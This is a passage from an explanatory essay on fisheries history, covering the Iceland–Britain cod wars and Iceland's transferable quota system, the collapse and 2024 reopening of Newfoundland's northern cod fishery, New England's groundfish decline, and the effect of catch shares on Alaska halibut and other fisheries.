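The new limit took effect in October 1975, and for British boats in November, when the London agreement ran out. Britain cared little about the waters between 50 and 200 miles, since its trawlers' best grounds were closer in. By then Iceland's Marine Research Institute had reported that the fish stocks were in serious trouble. Scientists advising both governments reviewed the report together and agreed. This surprised Britain's negotiator, Roy Hattersley, and a parliamentary committee later blamed his poor understanding of the stocks for the outcome of the dispute.

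Iceland was willing to let some foreign boats stay if they caught little cod. In November 1975 it allowed West German trawlers 60,000 tonnes of fish a year, including at most 5,000 of cod. Belgium got 6,500 tonnes, including up to 1,500 of cod, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of the British Parliament. Britain wanted far more cod. After talks in London in January 1976, Iceland's prime minister, Geir Hallgrímsson, promised to recommend a two-year deal allowing British boats 55,000 tonnes of cod and 10,000 tonnes of other fish. His coalition partners rejected it. Britain told its trawlers to go back to fishing "in these international waters" and promised to protect them, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard.

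The navy had already returned in November. Icelandic patrol boats cut nets and British frigates rammed the patrol boats, but the frigates were more fragile and many had to go home for repairs. On 19 February 1976 Iceland broke off relations with Britain, the only time one NATO member broke off relations with another during the Cold War. The two foreign ministers reached a settlement in Oslo at the start of June, after a NATO meeting there. According to Guðmundsson, its main term allowed 30 British trawlers to fish for six months. Britain had offered in 1972 to limit its catch to 185,000 tonnes a year, but by December 1976 it had no right to fish off Iceland at all. In the last dispute, as in that of 1958, it would have done better to accept the terms that Icelandic ministers had been ready to support earlier.

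### Why the weaker country won

Iceland had about 220,000 people and no navy. Steinsson, who also wrote the *Good Authority* article, argues that its politicians had very little room to compromise, because opponents, newspapers and voters treated concessions as something like treason. Guðmundsson's account of 1960 supports him. Iceland's foreign minister said afterwards that he could have accepted a plan letting foreign boats fish as close as six miles from shore for some years. But the government had a slim majority, and at least two of its own members, from fishing districts in the west, would have voted against the plan. In Britain, the trawling industry was angry and had influence in both main parties, but most voters had little at stake, so governments could give way with less political risk.

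The Americans tracked Soviet submarines from a base at Keflavik, near Reykjavik. Icelandic ministers warned repeatedly that they might have to close it or leave NATO. Losing the base would have been expensive for Iceland, since it often accounted for nearly 10% of the country's national income and 20% of its foreign currency, according to CEPA's *How Should the US Treat Greenland?*. When the government threatened to expel the Americans in 1973, about one Icelander in four signed a petition to keep them. But even if ministers did not want to carry out the threat, they could say that public anger would leave them no choice. In May 1976, some 10,000 people demonstrated against the base in Reykjavik, a city of about 82,000.

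Historians disagree most about how hard the United States pressed Britain to give in. In Steinsson's account, the United States bought up unsold Icelandic fish during the landing ban and put pressure on Britain behind the scenes in the three later disputes. Jóhannesson also finds American pressure to lift the ban. Guðmundsson writes that the United States did much less, easing imports of frozen fish in the 1950s and then mostly appealing for caution. He writes that President Richard Nixon refused to get involved in 1973 and that Donald Rumsfeld, then the American envoy to NATO, was told to stay out when he suggested doing more. In his account, the United States did not push Britain to concede until May 1976. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The 1971–1973 Cod War*, nevertheless conclude that both NATO and the United States pressed Britain in 1973. The accounts agree that NATO played a part that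 year, since Luns got the frigates withdrawn, but they differ over whether the Americans backed him.

Steinsson points out that naval protection also reduced the catch, because trawlers had to crowd into small zones for warships to guard them. Guðmundsson counts 20 to 30 frigates that Britain committed to the two disputes of the 1970s, when they were supposed to be ready for the Soviet navy. The British press complained that the operation cost far more than the fish were worth, and it became known that processors had turned much of the catch into cat food.

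Jóhannesson's thesis, *Troubled Waters*, attributes Britain's persistence to pressure from the trawling industry, national prestige, the principle of narrow territorial waters, fear of setting a precedent for other countries and the temptation to use superior power. Some officials knew the three-mile limit could not last, and one wrote in 1958 that it was "a dead duck". Jóhannesson adds that rivalry between departments kept the best-informed officials from getting their way.

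Jóhannesson also concludes that the conduct of Andrew Gilchrist, the British ambassador, hardly mattered. When protesters gathered outside his house in 1958, Gilchrist played bagpipe music at full volume, and the crowd broke his windows. Icelandic writers have blamed him for inflaming the dispute, but Jóhannesson points out that the two disputes of the 1970s followed much the same course under quieter ambassadors.

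The changing law of the sea was probably the main factor in the final dispute. Anthony Crosland, the foreign secretary who signed the settlement and MP for Grimsby, told the Commons in June 1976 that the trend towards 200-mile limits was "clearly irreversible", according to Hansard. Thirteen countries already had them, Canada, the United States and Norway had announced theirs, and Britain was about to claim its own. The law had helped Iceland less in the 1950s, when the Soviet market and Keflavik mattered more.

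### What happened to the British fleet

Crosland expected Britain to make up its losses closer to home. According to Hansard, he said Britain's total catch would stay roughly the same, though with "an enormous shift", if it got what it wanted in talks on European fishing limits. This was little comfort to Hull and Grimsby, whose largest trawlers had been built for long trips to northern cod grounds. Britain had told the International Court that those ships could not move to other North Atlantic grounds and still cover their costs. Norway and Canada then closed more alternatives by declaring 200-mile zones in 1977.

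The fisheries minister, Fred Peart, promised retraining for men who lost their jobs. According to Hansard, he also promised talks about compensation for fishermen who had no regular contracts and so could not claim the usual benefits. Many trawlermen had signed on for one trip at a time, and the authorities treated them as casual workers. They waited until 2000 for a government scheme that paid up to £20,000 each, and many died before then. Hull had well over a hundred distant-water trawlers in the early 1970s and only a few by the late 1980s. In 2019 its one remaining large distant-water trawler, the *Kirkella*, belonged to a company half owned by Samherji, an Icelandic fishing firm.

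### Icelandic trawlers replace British ones

The Marine Research Institute's 1975 warning, which Icelanders call the Black Report, applied to Icelandic boats as well as foreign ones. The Black Report recommended a total cod catch of no more than 230,000 tonnes for 1976. The catch that year was about 350,000 tonnes, most of it Icelandic.

Before the last foreign boats left, Iceland had begun buying modern stern trawlers, which haul their nets up a ramp at the back. It had a handful in 1970 and about a hundred by 1983. Public funds lent much of the money on easy terms, and high inflation then reduced the real value of the debts. Fishing towns wanted their own trawlers to keep their freezing plants supplied, and a town that held back would have left more cod for the others. Their members of parliament helped them get the loans.

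From 1977 the government limited the number of days a year on which each trawler could fish for cod. It did not effectively limit the number of trawlers, and each new one came with its own allowance of days. Owners could also fit stronger engines and better gear, or catch other species on days when they were not allowed to fish for cod. As the fleet grew, the government had to keep cutting the allowance, from 323 days per trawler in 1977 to 215 in 1981. A hundred trawlers with 215 days each have about as many fishing days in total as 67 trawlers with 323, but with the added expense of 33 more ships.

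The stock grew for a few years after the foreign boats left, helped by some good years for young cod, but Icelandic boats soon fished away the gain. The cod catch rose from about 370,000 tonnes in 1975, when foreigners still took part of it, to about 470,000 in 1981, then fell to 300,000 in 1983. The economist Ragnar Árnason estimated that the capital invested in Iceland's fishing fleet grew by more than 1,200% between 1945 and 1983, while the real value of the catch grew by about 300%. Gordon's theory predicts this kind of overcapacity in open-access fisheries, though this fishery now had a single national owner.

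### How the quotas work

The herring fishery provided a model for ending the race. The herring stock had collapsed in the late 1960s, and when fishing resumed in 1975 the government gave each boat a fixed share of the catch. From 1979 owners could trade these quotas. In 1984 the government extended vessel quotas to cod and other bottom-living fish, basing them mostly on each vessel's catch over the previous three years.

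The early cod quotas had large gaps. From 1985 owners could choose a limit on fishing days instead of a quota, and the smallest boats stayed largely outside the system, so people built more of them. The Fisheries Management Act of 1990 ended the fishing-days option and gave nearly all vessels a transferable quota, a share of the total allowable catch with no expiry date, which the owner could sell or lease. Some small boats kept fishing under separate rules until 2004.

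A vessel with 0.5% of the cod quota may catch 1,000 tonnes when the total catch limit is 200,000 tonnes, and 1,100 tonnes if the limit rises to 220,000. Its owner has no reason to hurry, because other boats cannot legally take that fish. The owner also gains if the stock recovers, since the same share then brings more fish and sells for a higher price.

Trading quota shifts the catch to the boats that can fish most cheaply. Suppose two boats each have quota for 500 tonnes of cod, which sells for $2 a kilogram. The first spends $1.60 to catch a kilogram and the second $1.10. The first boat therefore earns 40 cents a kilogram, or $200,000 a year. If the second boat has time to catch both quotas, it can pay up to 90 cents a kilogram to lease the first boat's share. At 65 cents, the first owner collects $325,000 without fishing, and each owner is $125,000 better off because the same fish cost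 $250,000 less to catch. But the first boat's crew lose their jobs, and the workers who processed its fish may lose theirs, though neither group has a say in the trade.

None of this protects the stock unless the government sets the total low enough and makes boats keep to it. For years it did not, as the cod figures show (in thousands of tonnes, rounded):

| Fishing year | Main control on Icelandic boats | Catch the scientists advised | Actual catch |
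|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | No effective limit | 230 | 350 |
| 1984 | First vessel quotas | 200 | 280 |
| 1987 | Vessel quotas or fishing days | 300 | 390 |
| 1991 | First year under the 1990 act | 240 | 310 |
| 1994/95 | Transferable quotas | 130 | 170 |

Ministers often set the total above the scientists' advice, and boats fishing under the exemptions pushed the catch higher still. The stock of cod aged four and over fell from more than 2 million tonnes in the mid-1950s to around 600,000 in the early 1990s, when vessel quotas had been in place for almost a decade. In 1995 the government adopted a rule that set the yearly catch at a quarter of this stock. In 2007 it cut the cod quota by a third, to 130,000 tonnes, and it later lowered the fraction to a fifth.

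The stock then recovered to more than a million tonnes, and the cod quota reached about 272,000 tonnes in 2019/20. Scientists later lowered their estimates of the stock, and the quota for the year to August 2026 was about 204,000 tonnes. World Ocean Review's *The fate of the cod* credits Iceland's zone with saving cod from overfishing by other countries, citing a catch of about a million tonnes a year, but that figure covers the whole Northeast Atlantic, including the large stock that Norway and Russia share. Iceland's own stock recovered about three decades after the foreign boats had gone, once the government had cut the quota and tightened its rule for the total catch.

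Transferable quotas more plausibly explain the gains in profit. Companies bought up quota shares and retired surplus ships, and the number of trawlers fell to fewer than 50. The industry now makes money and pays the state for access to the fish, while fleets in many other countries rely partly on subsidies. Supporters of the quotas argue that they also helped the stock, because owners with a permanent share had a reason to accept the deep cuts of 1995 and 2007. This is plausible, but Iceland adopted the catch rule and the quotas too close together for anyone to separate their effects cleanly.

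### Who owns the right to fish

The first article of the 1990 act declares the fish stocks the common property of the Icelandic nation. Critics ask why the state gave the right to catch them to people who happened to own boats in the early 1980s. Those owners paid nothing for shares that later sold for large sums, while crew members who had caught the same fish received no shares. Fishermen who started later had to buy or lease quota from those who had received it free or from later buyers.

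Ownership also became more concentrated. The ten largest companies held about a quarter of all quota in the early 1990s and about two thirds by 2021. The law caps any one company's holding at 12% of the total, but critics say that families and firms with stakes in one another can get around the cap.

When a company sold its quota or merged with another, a village could lose its main employer without having any say. In 1997 Samherji took over the company that ran the *Guðbjörg*, a large trawler from Ísafjörður in the Westfjords, and promised that the ship would stay yellow and keep working from the town. Within a few years Samherji had moved the ship to its German subsidiary. Icelanders still quote the promise when they argue about quotas.

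Defenders of the system reply that young people were leaving small fishing villages long before 1984, and that better roads and freezing fish at sea would have closed many village plants anyway. They also point out that most quota has changed hands since the first allocation, so taking it back would mostly punish companies that paid the market price, while the people who received it free and sold it would keep their money. This is a strong objection to confiscating quota but a weaker one to charging a fee for it, because companies that bought quota had no guarantee that the state would never tax it.

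Legal challenges to Iceland's quota system have had mixed results. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that restricted fishing licences to owners of boats already in the fleet, because it breached equality and the freedom to work. Parliament opened the licences to more boats, but a newcomer still needed quota to catch much. In 2000 the same court upheld the quota system itself. Two fishermen who had been convicted of fishing without quota then took their case to the UN Human Rights Committee. In 2007 a majority of its members found that Iceland had discriminated against them by letting the original quota holders keep a permanent privilege over a public resource. The committee's views do not bind Iceland as a court judgment would, and the government kept the system.

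Iceland did make some concessions. Since 2009, people with small boats have been able to catch a limited amount of fish with hooks each summer without owning quota. They share one catch limit, so they have a reason to fish as early in the season as they can, and in some years the government has closed the fishery weeks early because they had reached the limit. The race to fish has thus returned on a small scale in the part of the fishery meant to be open to everyone. The government also sets aside some quota for struggling villages.

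The largest recent fight was over the fee that quota holders pay the state. Big companies often sell fish to their own processing plants, and the government argued that they recorded these sales at prices that were too low, which reduced the profits used to calculate the fee. In 2025 it proposed using market prices instead, which would roughly double the fee. Industry groups warned that the change would hurt processing jobs in coastal towns. The opposition prolonged the debate until it was the longest in the history of Iceland's parliament. In July the speaker invoked a rarely used power to force a vote, and the bill passed.

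### Fish and the vote on Europe

Icelanders who disagree about who should hold quotas often agree that foreigners should not set them. Iceland applied to join the European Union in 2009, during its banking crisis. The talks slowed before reaching fisheries, while Iceland was also quarrelling with the EU over its mackerel quotas, and a new government ended the talks in 2013. Another government held a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to restart them. Voters rejected the proposal by 52.8% to 47.2%, on a turnout of 82.5%, according to KSL's *Iceland rejects EU-accession talks in close-fought referendum*. Central Reykjavik voted in favour, while the suburbs and the countryside voted against.

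The EU divides fishing quotas partly according to which countries' boats have fished a stock in the past. Some Icelandic officials therefore argued that Iceland would keep its fish inside the EU, because it had expelled foreign boats in the 1970s and no EU country had fished its waters for decades. Guðrún Hafsteinsdóttir, who led the campaign against the talks, replied that any flexibility the EU offered at first would not last.

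Strong (2026), in *Iceland's EU vote was really about fish*, attributes the result to fears that Brussels would weaken national control over quotas and fishing waters. An EU diplomat quoted by KSL also named fishing, along with independence, as decisive. Vilborg Ása Guðjónsdóttir, a researcher at the University of Iceland, said the main reason was that voters saw no economic or military urgency to join. Fishing still provides about 40% of Iceland's export revenue and, counting its indirect effects, about 15% of national income. Both figures are lower than during the cod wars, but the vote was so close that either concern about fishing or the lack of urgency could account for the margin.

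## Newfoundland and New England: domestic boats replace foreign ones

Canada and the United States gained their 200-mile zones without a cod war. Canada's took effect on 1 January 1977 and the American one two months later. Foreign trawlers left most of the best grounds in the northwest Atlantic or stayed only by permission. Fishermen in both countries expected good years, and their governments helped them buy boats. In 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery, once among the largest in the world. Two years later, New England's main groundfish (cod, haddock and other species that live near the seabed) were close to their lowest levels on record.

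### Northern cod before 1977

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, as far south as the northern Grand Banks. Emery (1992), in *The Northern Cod Crisis*, a paper for Canada's parliament, puts the average catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year. Factory trawlers then began to fish the dense schools that gather offshore in winter to spawn. In 1968 the catch reached about 810,000 tonnes. Foreign boats from 12 countries, led by Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, took about 690,000 tonnes of that, according to Baird, Bishop and Murphy in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. The Canadian catch had stayed fairly steady, so foreign boats accounted for the growth.

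The stock of northern cod aged three and over shrank from just over 2.5 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 500,000 in the mid-1970s, according to U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*. An international commission set catch limits from 1973, but they were too high to restrain fishing. The 1974 limit was 657,000 tonnes, and all the fleets together caught only about 372,000.

The table gives catches in thousands of tonnes, rounded, from the figures in Baird and colleagues and in Emery.

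| Year | Canadian boats | Foreign boats | Total allowable catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 120 | 690 | none |
| 1974 | 36 | 336 | 657 |
| 1983 | 214 | 18 | 260 |
| 1986 | 190 | 61 | 266 |
| 1988 | 242 | 27 | 266 |
| 1991 | 120 | 49 | 190 |

At first, the new zone did what Canada wanted. The government cut the foreign fleets' allocations, the total catch fell to about 138,000 tonnes in 1978, and the stock grew to about 1.2 million tonnes by 1984. Some of that growth was luck, because many of the cod born in the years just before the zone had survived.

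Canada's stated policy on catches was also cautious. The old commission had based its first limits on the fishing rate that would give the largest yield. Canada chose a lower rate, which meant taking about 16% of the catchable stock each year, and until 1983 it aimed to fish at only four fifths of that rate so the stock could rebuild.

### Public money and bigger boats

The Canadian industry had too many boats and plants before the zone existed. Canadian and foreign fleets had both multiplied by 1974, but the foreigners got most of the blame for overfishing, as the Canadian Museum of History's *Trends in management* notes. After the industry ran into trouble that year, Ottawa set aside about C$130 million in special aid between July 1974 and March 1977 to keep it going, according to a policy paper by the Government of Canada (1976). In the same paper, the government expected the coming zone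 to give fishing a larger part in the country's development.

Canada's fisheries minister had already warned in 1973 that building too many boats would dilute the benefits of a larger catch, and the 1976 policy acknowledged that the industry had deep problems. *Input controls vs. rights-based management* (Gardner 1995) quotes both statements and describes what happened next. After 1977 the number of fishermen in Atlantic Canada rose by a third, and the numbers of processing plants and plant workers rose by almost two thirds. The government stopped issuing new licences for the main fisheries, which kept the number of boats roughly stable, but owners replaced their boats with larger and better-equipped ones. When officials restricted the size of replacement boats, builders designed hulls that met the rules and still allowed larger catches. Each owner's income depended on his share of the catch,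 so Canadians kept competing with one another for fish.

Ottawa also encouraged small-boat fishermen to expand. In a 1978 speech the fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, promised coastal communities the first claim on the fish. He looked forward to the day when inshore fishermen could afford boats that went farther, caught more and worked a longer season. Unemployment insurance kept people in the industry when fishing did not pay. By the mid-1980s fishermen received about $12 in benefits for every dollar they paid in premiums, and in some areas they received more in benefits than they earned from fish.

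Two governments were adding to this capacity. Ottawa managed the fish and licensed the fishermen, while Newfoundland licensed the plants and helped fishermen pay for boats and gear. A review panel under Leslie Harris later explained that everyone with a new licence, plant or loan expected enough fish to justify it, and then pressed for a higher quota. The earlier worked example treated a coastal state as a single owner choosing a fleet, but off Newfoundland two governments with different aims were making that choice.

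High interest rates, rising fuel costs and weak American demand pushed the industry towards bankruptcy in 1981. A federal task force under Michael Kirby recommended putting the industry's ability to survive without aid ahead of the number of jobs. Most people who knew the fishery thought the government had been doing the reverse, or at best giving the two equal weight. But the task force also forecast that the Canadian quota for northern cod would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, which made shrinking the industry look less urgent. The total quota for all countries never rose above 266,000 tonnes. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) lists such long-range forecasts among the ways that scientific error can cause overfishing, because people build boats in expectation of catches that don't materialize.

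### How scientists overestimated the stock

Government scientists couldn't count cod directly, so they estimated the stock from the catches of research ships, which towed nets through the area each year, and from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The data from research ships always produced the lower estimate. Baird and two colleagues explain that the scientists usually chose a figure about halfway between the two because they had no grounds for trusting one more than the other. All three worked for the fisheries department, and two of them had written the 1987 assessment that proved badly wrong.

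The trawlers' catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The scientists attributed this mainly to more fish, but part of it came from a more efficient fleet. Trawlers can also keep their nets full while a stock shrinks, because cod gather in schools and skippers go where the schools are. If a trawler still finds one school a day after half the schools are gone, its catch rate stays the same.

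A high survey result in 1986 made things worse. The research surveys of 1984 and 1985 had found few cod, but the water had been unusually cold and the scientists suspected that the fish had moved out of reach. When the 1986 survey found far more, they were ready to believe it. In 1987 they estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes of fish aged four and over. By 1990 they had concluded that the 1986 stock was only about 60% of what they had estimated. A quota meant to take 16% of a stock takes about 27% if the stock is only 60% of the expected size. Gardner writes that fishing had been killing northern cod at at least twice the projected rate since 1977.

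*Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* cautions that researchers had not checked some of the supposed lessons of the collapse, including the one about catch rates, against the available data. The overestimate is not in doubt, whatever its main cause.

### Warnings and the moratorium

Inshore fishermen noticed a problem before the official estimates changed. They fished close to the coast with traps, gillnets and lines, and could not follow the cod offshore as trawlers could. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, and they openly questioned the official view of the stock. A 1987 review found that scientists had been underestimating how many cod the boats were killing, but even its highest estimate later proved too low.

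In January 1989 federal scientists advised limiting the year's catch to 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota. The minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which he said would "minimize job losses" and keep the stock near its present size. The catch was about 253,000 tonnes. In March 1990 the Harris panel called for an immediate cut in fishing. The government accepted most of the panel's recommendations but refused to lower that year's quota further, citing the hardship a cut would cause. In May it announced a five-year, C$584 million programme to help the industry adjust.

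By early 1992 offshore trawlers were finding few fish, and most of those were small. Scientists estimated that the spawning stock had fallen in four years from about 400,000 tonnes to between 72,000 and 110,000. On 2 July the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, a Newfoundlander, announced a two-year moratorium on fishing for northern cod. Angry fishermen tried to force their way into his press conference.

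The government first expected 9,000 fishermen and 10,000 plant workers to need emergency payments, which started at C$225 a week. That proved too low (Schrank and Roy 2013, *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*). As Canada closed other groundfish fisheries over the next few years, the number of people out of work across the Atlantic provinces reached about 40,000 (Brubaker 2000, *Unnatural Disaster*). The moratorium on northern cod lasted 32 years.

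### Canadian quotas, foreign trawlers and cold water

Many Canadians blamed foreign fleets for the second collapse, as they had for the first. The northeastern edge of the Grand Banks, known as the Nose, lies outside the 200-mile line, and European boats fished there from 1986 in defiance of a ban by the regional fisheries organisation. In 1991 Canadian patrols estimated the foreign catch at about 49,000 tonnes, more than a quarter of the total, while European governments reported much less. This fishing hurt a stock that was already in trouble. But on average only 3% to 5% of the northern cod were outside the line at any time, and Canadian boats took roughly three quarters or more of the catch in every year the table shows from 1983 to 1988. In 1988 they took 242,000 tonnes, nearly double the total catch that scientists advised for all countries the following January.

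The case for cold water is stronger. When Crosbie announced the moratorium, he blamed "primarily" ecological causes, an explanation that suited his department because it had approved the quotas. Still, several species that boats hardly fished, including grenadier, declined at the same time, and cod kept disappearing after the fishery closed. The latest assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose sharply. Normally, at least two thirds of cod aged five and over would survive these causes for a year. At the peak, around 1992 to 1994, only about 8% would. Capelin, the small fish that cod feed on, had collapsed in 1991.

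The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers replied in 1994 that cod had survived colder seas at times in the nineteenth century. They attributed the collapse to overfishing alone. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) compared several cod stocks, in which the death rate from fishing rose as the populations fell, and reached a similar conclusion. Estimates of natural deaths also depend on the model. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, pointed out that an earlier estimate had assumed that survey errors for fish of different ages were unrelated. If boats threw away more young cod than a model allows for, the model counts those fish as natural deaths.

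Ken Drinkwater, a government scientist, offered the most convincing account in 2002. He agreed that overfishing was the main cause, but argued that a long cold spell had also slowed the cod's growth and reduced their breeding. The nineteenth-century stock had contained fish of many ages and could survive several bad years in a row. By the late 1980s fishing had removed most of the older fish, leaving the stock much less able to do so. Schrank and Roy found no consensus in 2013, with some senior scientists still naming the environment as the main cause. But the cold does not excuse the decision to set the 1989 quota at almost twice the scientists' figure.

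Government scientists who blamed overfishing had trouble saying so publicly. The department formally reprimanded Myers in 1995 after he told a newspaper that overfishing was the only cause. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* documents non-scientific influence on what the department published about cod.

Brubaker argues that the collapse would almost certainly not have happened if fishermen, companies and communities had held permanent rights to the stock, because they would have had a reason to leave fish in the water. Newfoundland offers a partial test of this argument, because the large trawler companies had their own quotas from 1982. Gardner credits these quotas with ending the race among trawlers and improving the quality of the fish. But the trawlers still helped destroy the stock, because their quotas were shares of a total catch limit that was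 far too high. Brubaker could fairly answer that the companies did not set that limit or hold secure rights to the whole stock. But even an owner with every reason to conserve would have needed a better estimate of the number of fish.

### The reopening in 2024

The northern cod stock was at its lowest in the mid-1990s and stayed low for years. Most of the recovery came between 2010 and 2016 and again from 2025. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, raised the quota to 38,000 in 2025 and announced 59,000 for the season that began in July 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Boats under 65 feet long get 70% of the new quota and large offshore vessels get about 19%, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*.

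The 2026 assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a likely range of 423,000 to 696,000, and the chance that it is in the "healthy" category at 70%. But scientists have lowered the thresholds for these categories, and according to the assessment, the stock's status has improved more than the weight of fish alone would justify. If boats catch about 64,000 tonnes a year, the scenario closest to the new quota, there is an estimated 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if there is no fishing. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) objected to the quota increase, which came a month after the government extended recreational fishing to seven days a week.

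Boats now kill only about 4% of the older cod each year, so the fishery is far from the conditions of 1989. But a minister faces a similar decision, weighing jobs in coastal towns against an estimate that scientists have revised several times.

### New England abandons its quotas

Foreign fleets also fished Georges Bank, a shallow fishing ground east of Cape Cod, in the 1960s. Soviet and other factory trawlers helped push the haddock catch there to about 150,000 tonnes in 1965, roughly three times its earlier average, and the stock then collapsed. New England's fishermen lobbied hard for a 200-mile limit, and Congress enacted one in the Fishery Conservation and Management Act of 1976, usually called the Magnuson Act after Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington state.

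The act created eight regional councils to write fishing plans for federal waters, subject to approval by the commerce secretary. State and federal officials sat on them alongside members whom the secretary chose from governors' lists. Many of these appointees fished or ran fish businesses and could vote on rules that affected their own income. The plans had to aim for an "optimum yield", which the act defined as the maximum sustainable yield "as modified by" economic, social or ecological factors. A council could therefore approve a catch above the sustainable maximum if it thought the region needed the money.

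Federal money made boats cheaper. The government guaranteed private loans for fishing vessels, so banks would lend on easier terms. Owners could defer tax on profits they put into a special fund for building or refitting boats, and buyers of new boats could claim the same investment tax credit as other businesses. Congress had created most of these benefits before 1976, but the zone gave people a much better reason to use them. The number of boats fishing from New England rose from 825 in 1977 to 1,423 in 1983, and the new boats were generally larger, with better electronics for finding fish.

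The New England council began with catch quotas for cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder, which the growing fleet used up within months. The council tried dividing the quotas by season and by size of boat, and limiting what each boat could land per trip. Fishermen misreported what they caught and where, or threw fish back dead once they had reached a limit. Many also distrusted the scientists' estimates because they were seeing plenty of fish themselves. In 1982 the council dropped the quotas and relied instead on minimum sizes for landed fish, seasonal closures of spawning grounds and a minimum mesh size, which lets small fish escape from the net.

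None of these rules limited the number of boats or the total catch. Landings of cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder peaked in the early 1980s and then fell. In 1984 the International Court of Justice awarded the northeastern part of Georges Bank to Canada, which left the enlarged American fleet with less ground to fish. By the early 1990s all three species were near record lows on the bank. Foreign fleets could not have caused this second decline, because all of Georges Bank lies inside the American and Canadian zones.

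The council acted only after the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued the federal government in 1991 for failing to prevent overfishing. From 1994 new rules stopped most newcomers from joining the fishery and cut the days boats could spend at sea. That December the government closed about 17,000 square kilometres of fishing grounds. It then spent roughly $25 million buying out 79 boats, although it had earlier helped owners borrow for new ones. Haddock recovered strongly, but cod did not, partly because the Gulf of Maine has warmed. American cod landings fell from around 50,000 tonnes a year in the early 1980s to under 1,000 by the early 2020s.

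### Alaska halibut and the one-day season

A firm catch limit, which New England lacked, was not enough to stop boats from racing for fish in Alaska's halibut fishery. A joint American and Canadian commission had limited the Pacific halibut catch by area since the 1930s, and it generally closed the fishery in time to keep to the limit. But any American could enter the fishery cheaply, so boats competed for shares of a fixed total.

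In the early 1970s the halibut season in the Gulf of Alaska lasted around 150 days. By the early 1990s the main areas opened only two or three times a year, for about 24 hours each time. More than 3,000 boats went out, whatever the weather. Crews set more line than they could haul back before the closure, and the hooks left on the bottom kept killing fish. Processors received most of the year's halibut in a few days and had to freeze it, though fresh fish sold for more.

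In the earlier worked example, 200 boats needed a full year to take 120,000 tonnes from a stock of 600,000. If the government holds the catch to that amount but lets anyone join, a fleet of 400 boats finishes in six months. Each boat earns $300,000 against costs of $200,000, so more people buy boats. Entry stops at 600 boats, when the $120 million of fish just covers the cost of the fleet and the season lasts four months. The stock is as large as under a sole owner, but the $80 million profit is gone. If half of a boat's cost arises only while it is fishing, idle boats are cheaper to keep, so the fleet grows to 1,000 boats and the season shrinks to 73 days. Many halibut boats worked in other fisheries for the rest of the year, so joining the halibut race cost them very little.

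In 1995 the United States gave halibut boat owners transferable quotas, which work much like Iceland's. The season immediately lengthened to 245 days, from mid-March to mid-November. The number of boats landing halibut fell from more than 3,000 in 1994 to about 2,000 in 1995, and it kept falling. Crews could wait for good weather, and more of the catch reached shops fresh. As in Iceland, the change put some crew members out of work, and several small coastal villages lost quota when local owners sold it.

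British Columbia's fishery is a better comparison for Alaska's than Alaska's own past. Its boats fished the same species under the same commission, and their season had shrunk from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. Canada introduced individual quotas there in 1991, and the season soon grew to about eight months. Alaska kept its one-day openings until it adopted quotas in 1995. Weather, fish prices or a change in the stock would be unlikely to lengthen one season and not the other.

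### Whether quotas slow fishing elsewhere

Halibut could still be an unusual case, since supporters of individual quotas naturally cite the successes. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares (individual quotas and similar rights held by groups) with similar fisheries that had not. It measured how evenly landings were spread over the year in each matched pair, before and after the change. The comparison removes influences common to both fisheries. For example, if landings spread from four months to seven in a fishery with catch shares, and from four to five in its match, the method attributes two of the three extra months to catch shares. On average, catch shares significantly lengthened the season.

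The matching is this design's weak point. Managers choose which fisheries get catch shares, often because the race there is especially bad, and no other fishery is an exact match. Boats may also move from a fishery with catch shares to one without and speed up the race there, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the result agrees with what happened to halibut on both sides of the border.

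In *The Effect of Rights-Based Fisheries Management on Risk Taking and Fishing Safety*, Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) combined fishing trip records with weather data to measure the risks that sablefish fishermen took on the American west coast. These fishermen had raced through very short seasons before catch shares gave them months to fish. The change reduced the average yearly rate of fishing on days with high winds by 79%.

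These studies measure the speed and danger of fishing, but a slower fishery can still take too many fish, as Newfoundland's trawlers did. Individual quotas also give crews a new reason to waste fish, because a crew that may land only a fixed weight can earn more by discarding small, cheap fish and keeping large ones. Gardner reports this practice in Canada.

### Why governments enlarged the fleets

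Canada and the United States were not unusual. According to a 1984 strategy endorsed by a world fisheries conference, open access continued inside most of the wider national zones, which were a "necessary but insufficient" step towards controlling it. FAO's *Recent Developments Concerning the Conservation and Management of High Seas Fisheries* reproduces the text.

Blaming foreign fleets made expansion easier to defend. Those fleets had caused most of the damage in the 1960s, and the fish increased after they left. If foreign fishing had been the whole problem, Canadians and Americans could safely build boats to take the share the foreign fleets had given up. This belief probably influenced fishermen and their bankers more than officials, since Canadian ministers had warned about overcapacity before the zone existed.

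Jobs explain more, because many towns in Newfoundland had no other large employer. A new plant or boat created work before the next election, while the damage to the stock came years later and fell on everyone who fished it. Schrank (1995), in *Extended fisheries jurisdiction*, found that Canada had recognised its overcapacity several times and that every attempt to cut employment in the fishery had failed. After the collapse, the government was trying to halve the fishery's capacity to catch and process fish.

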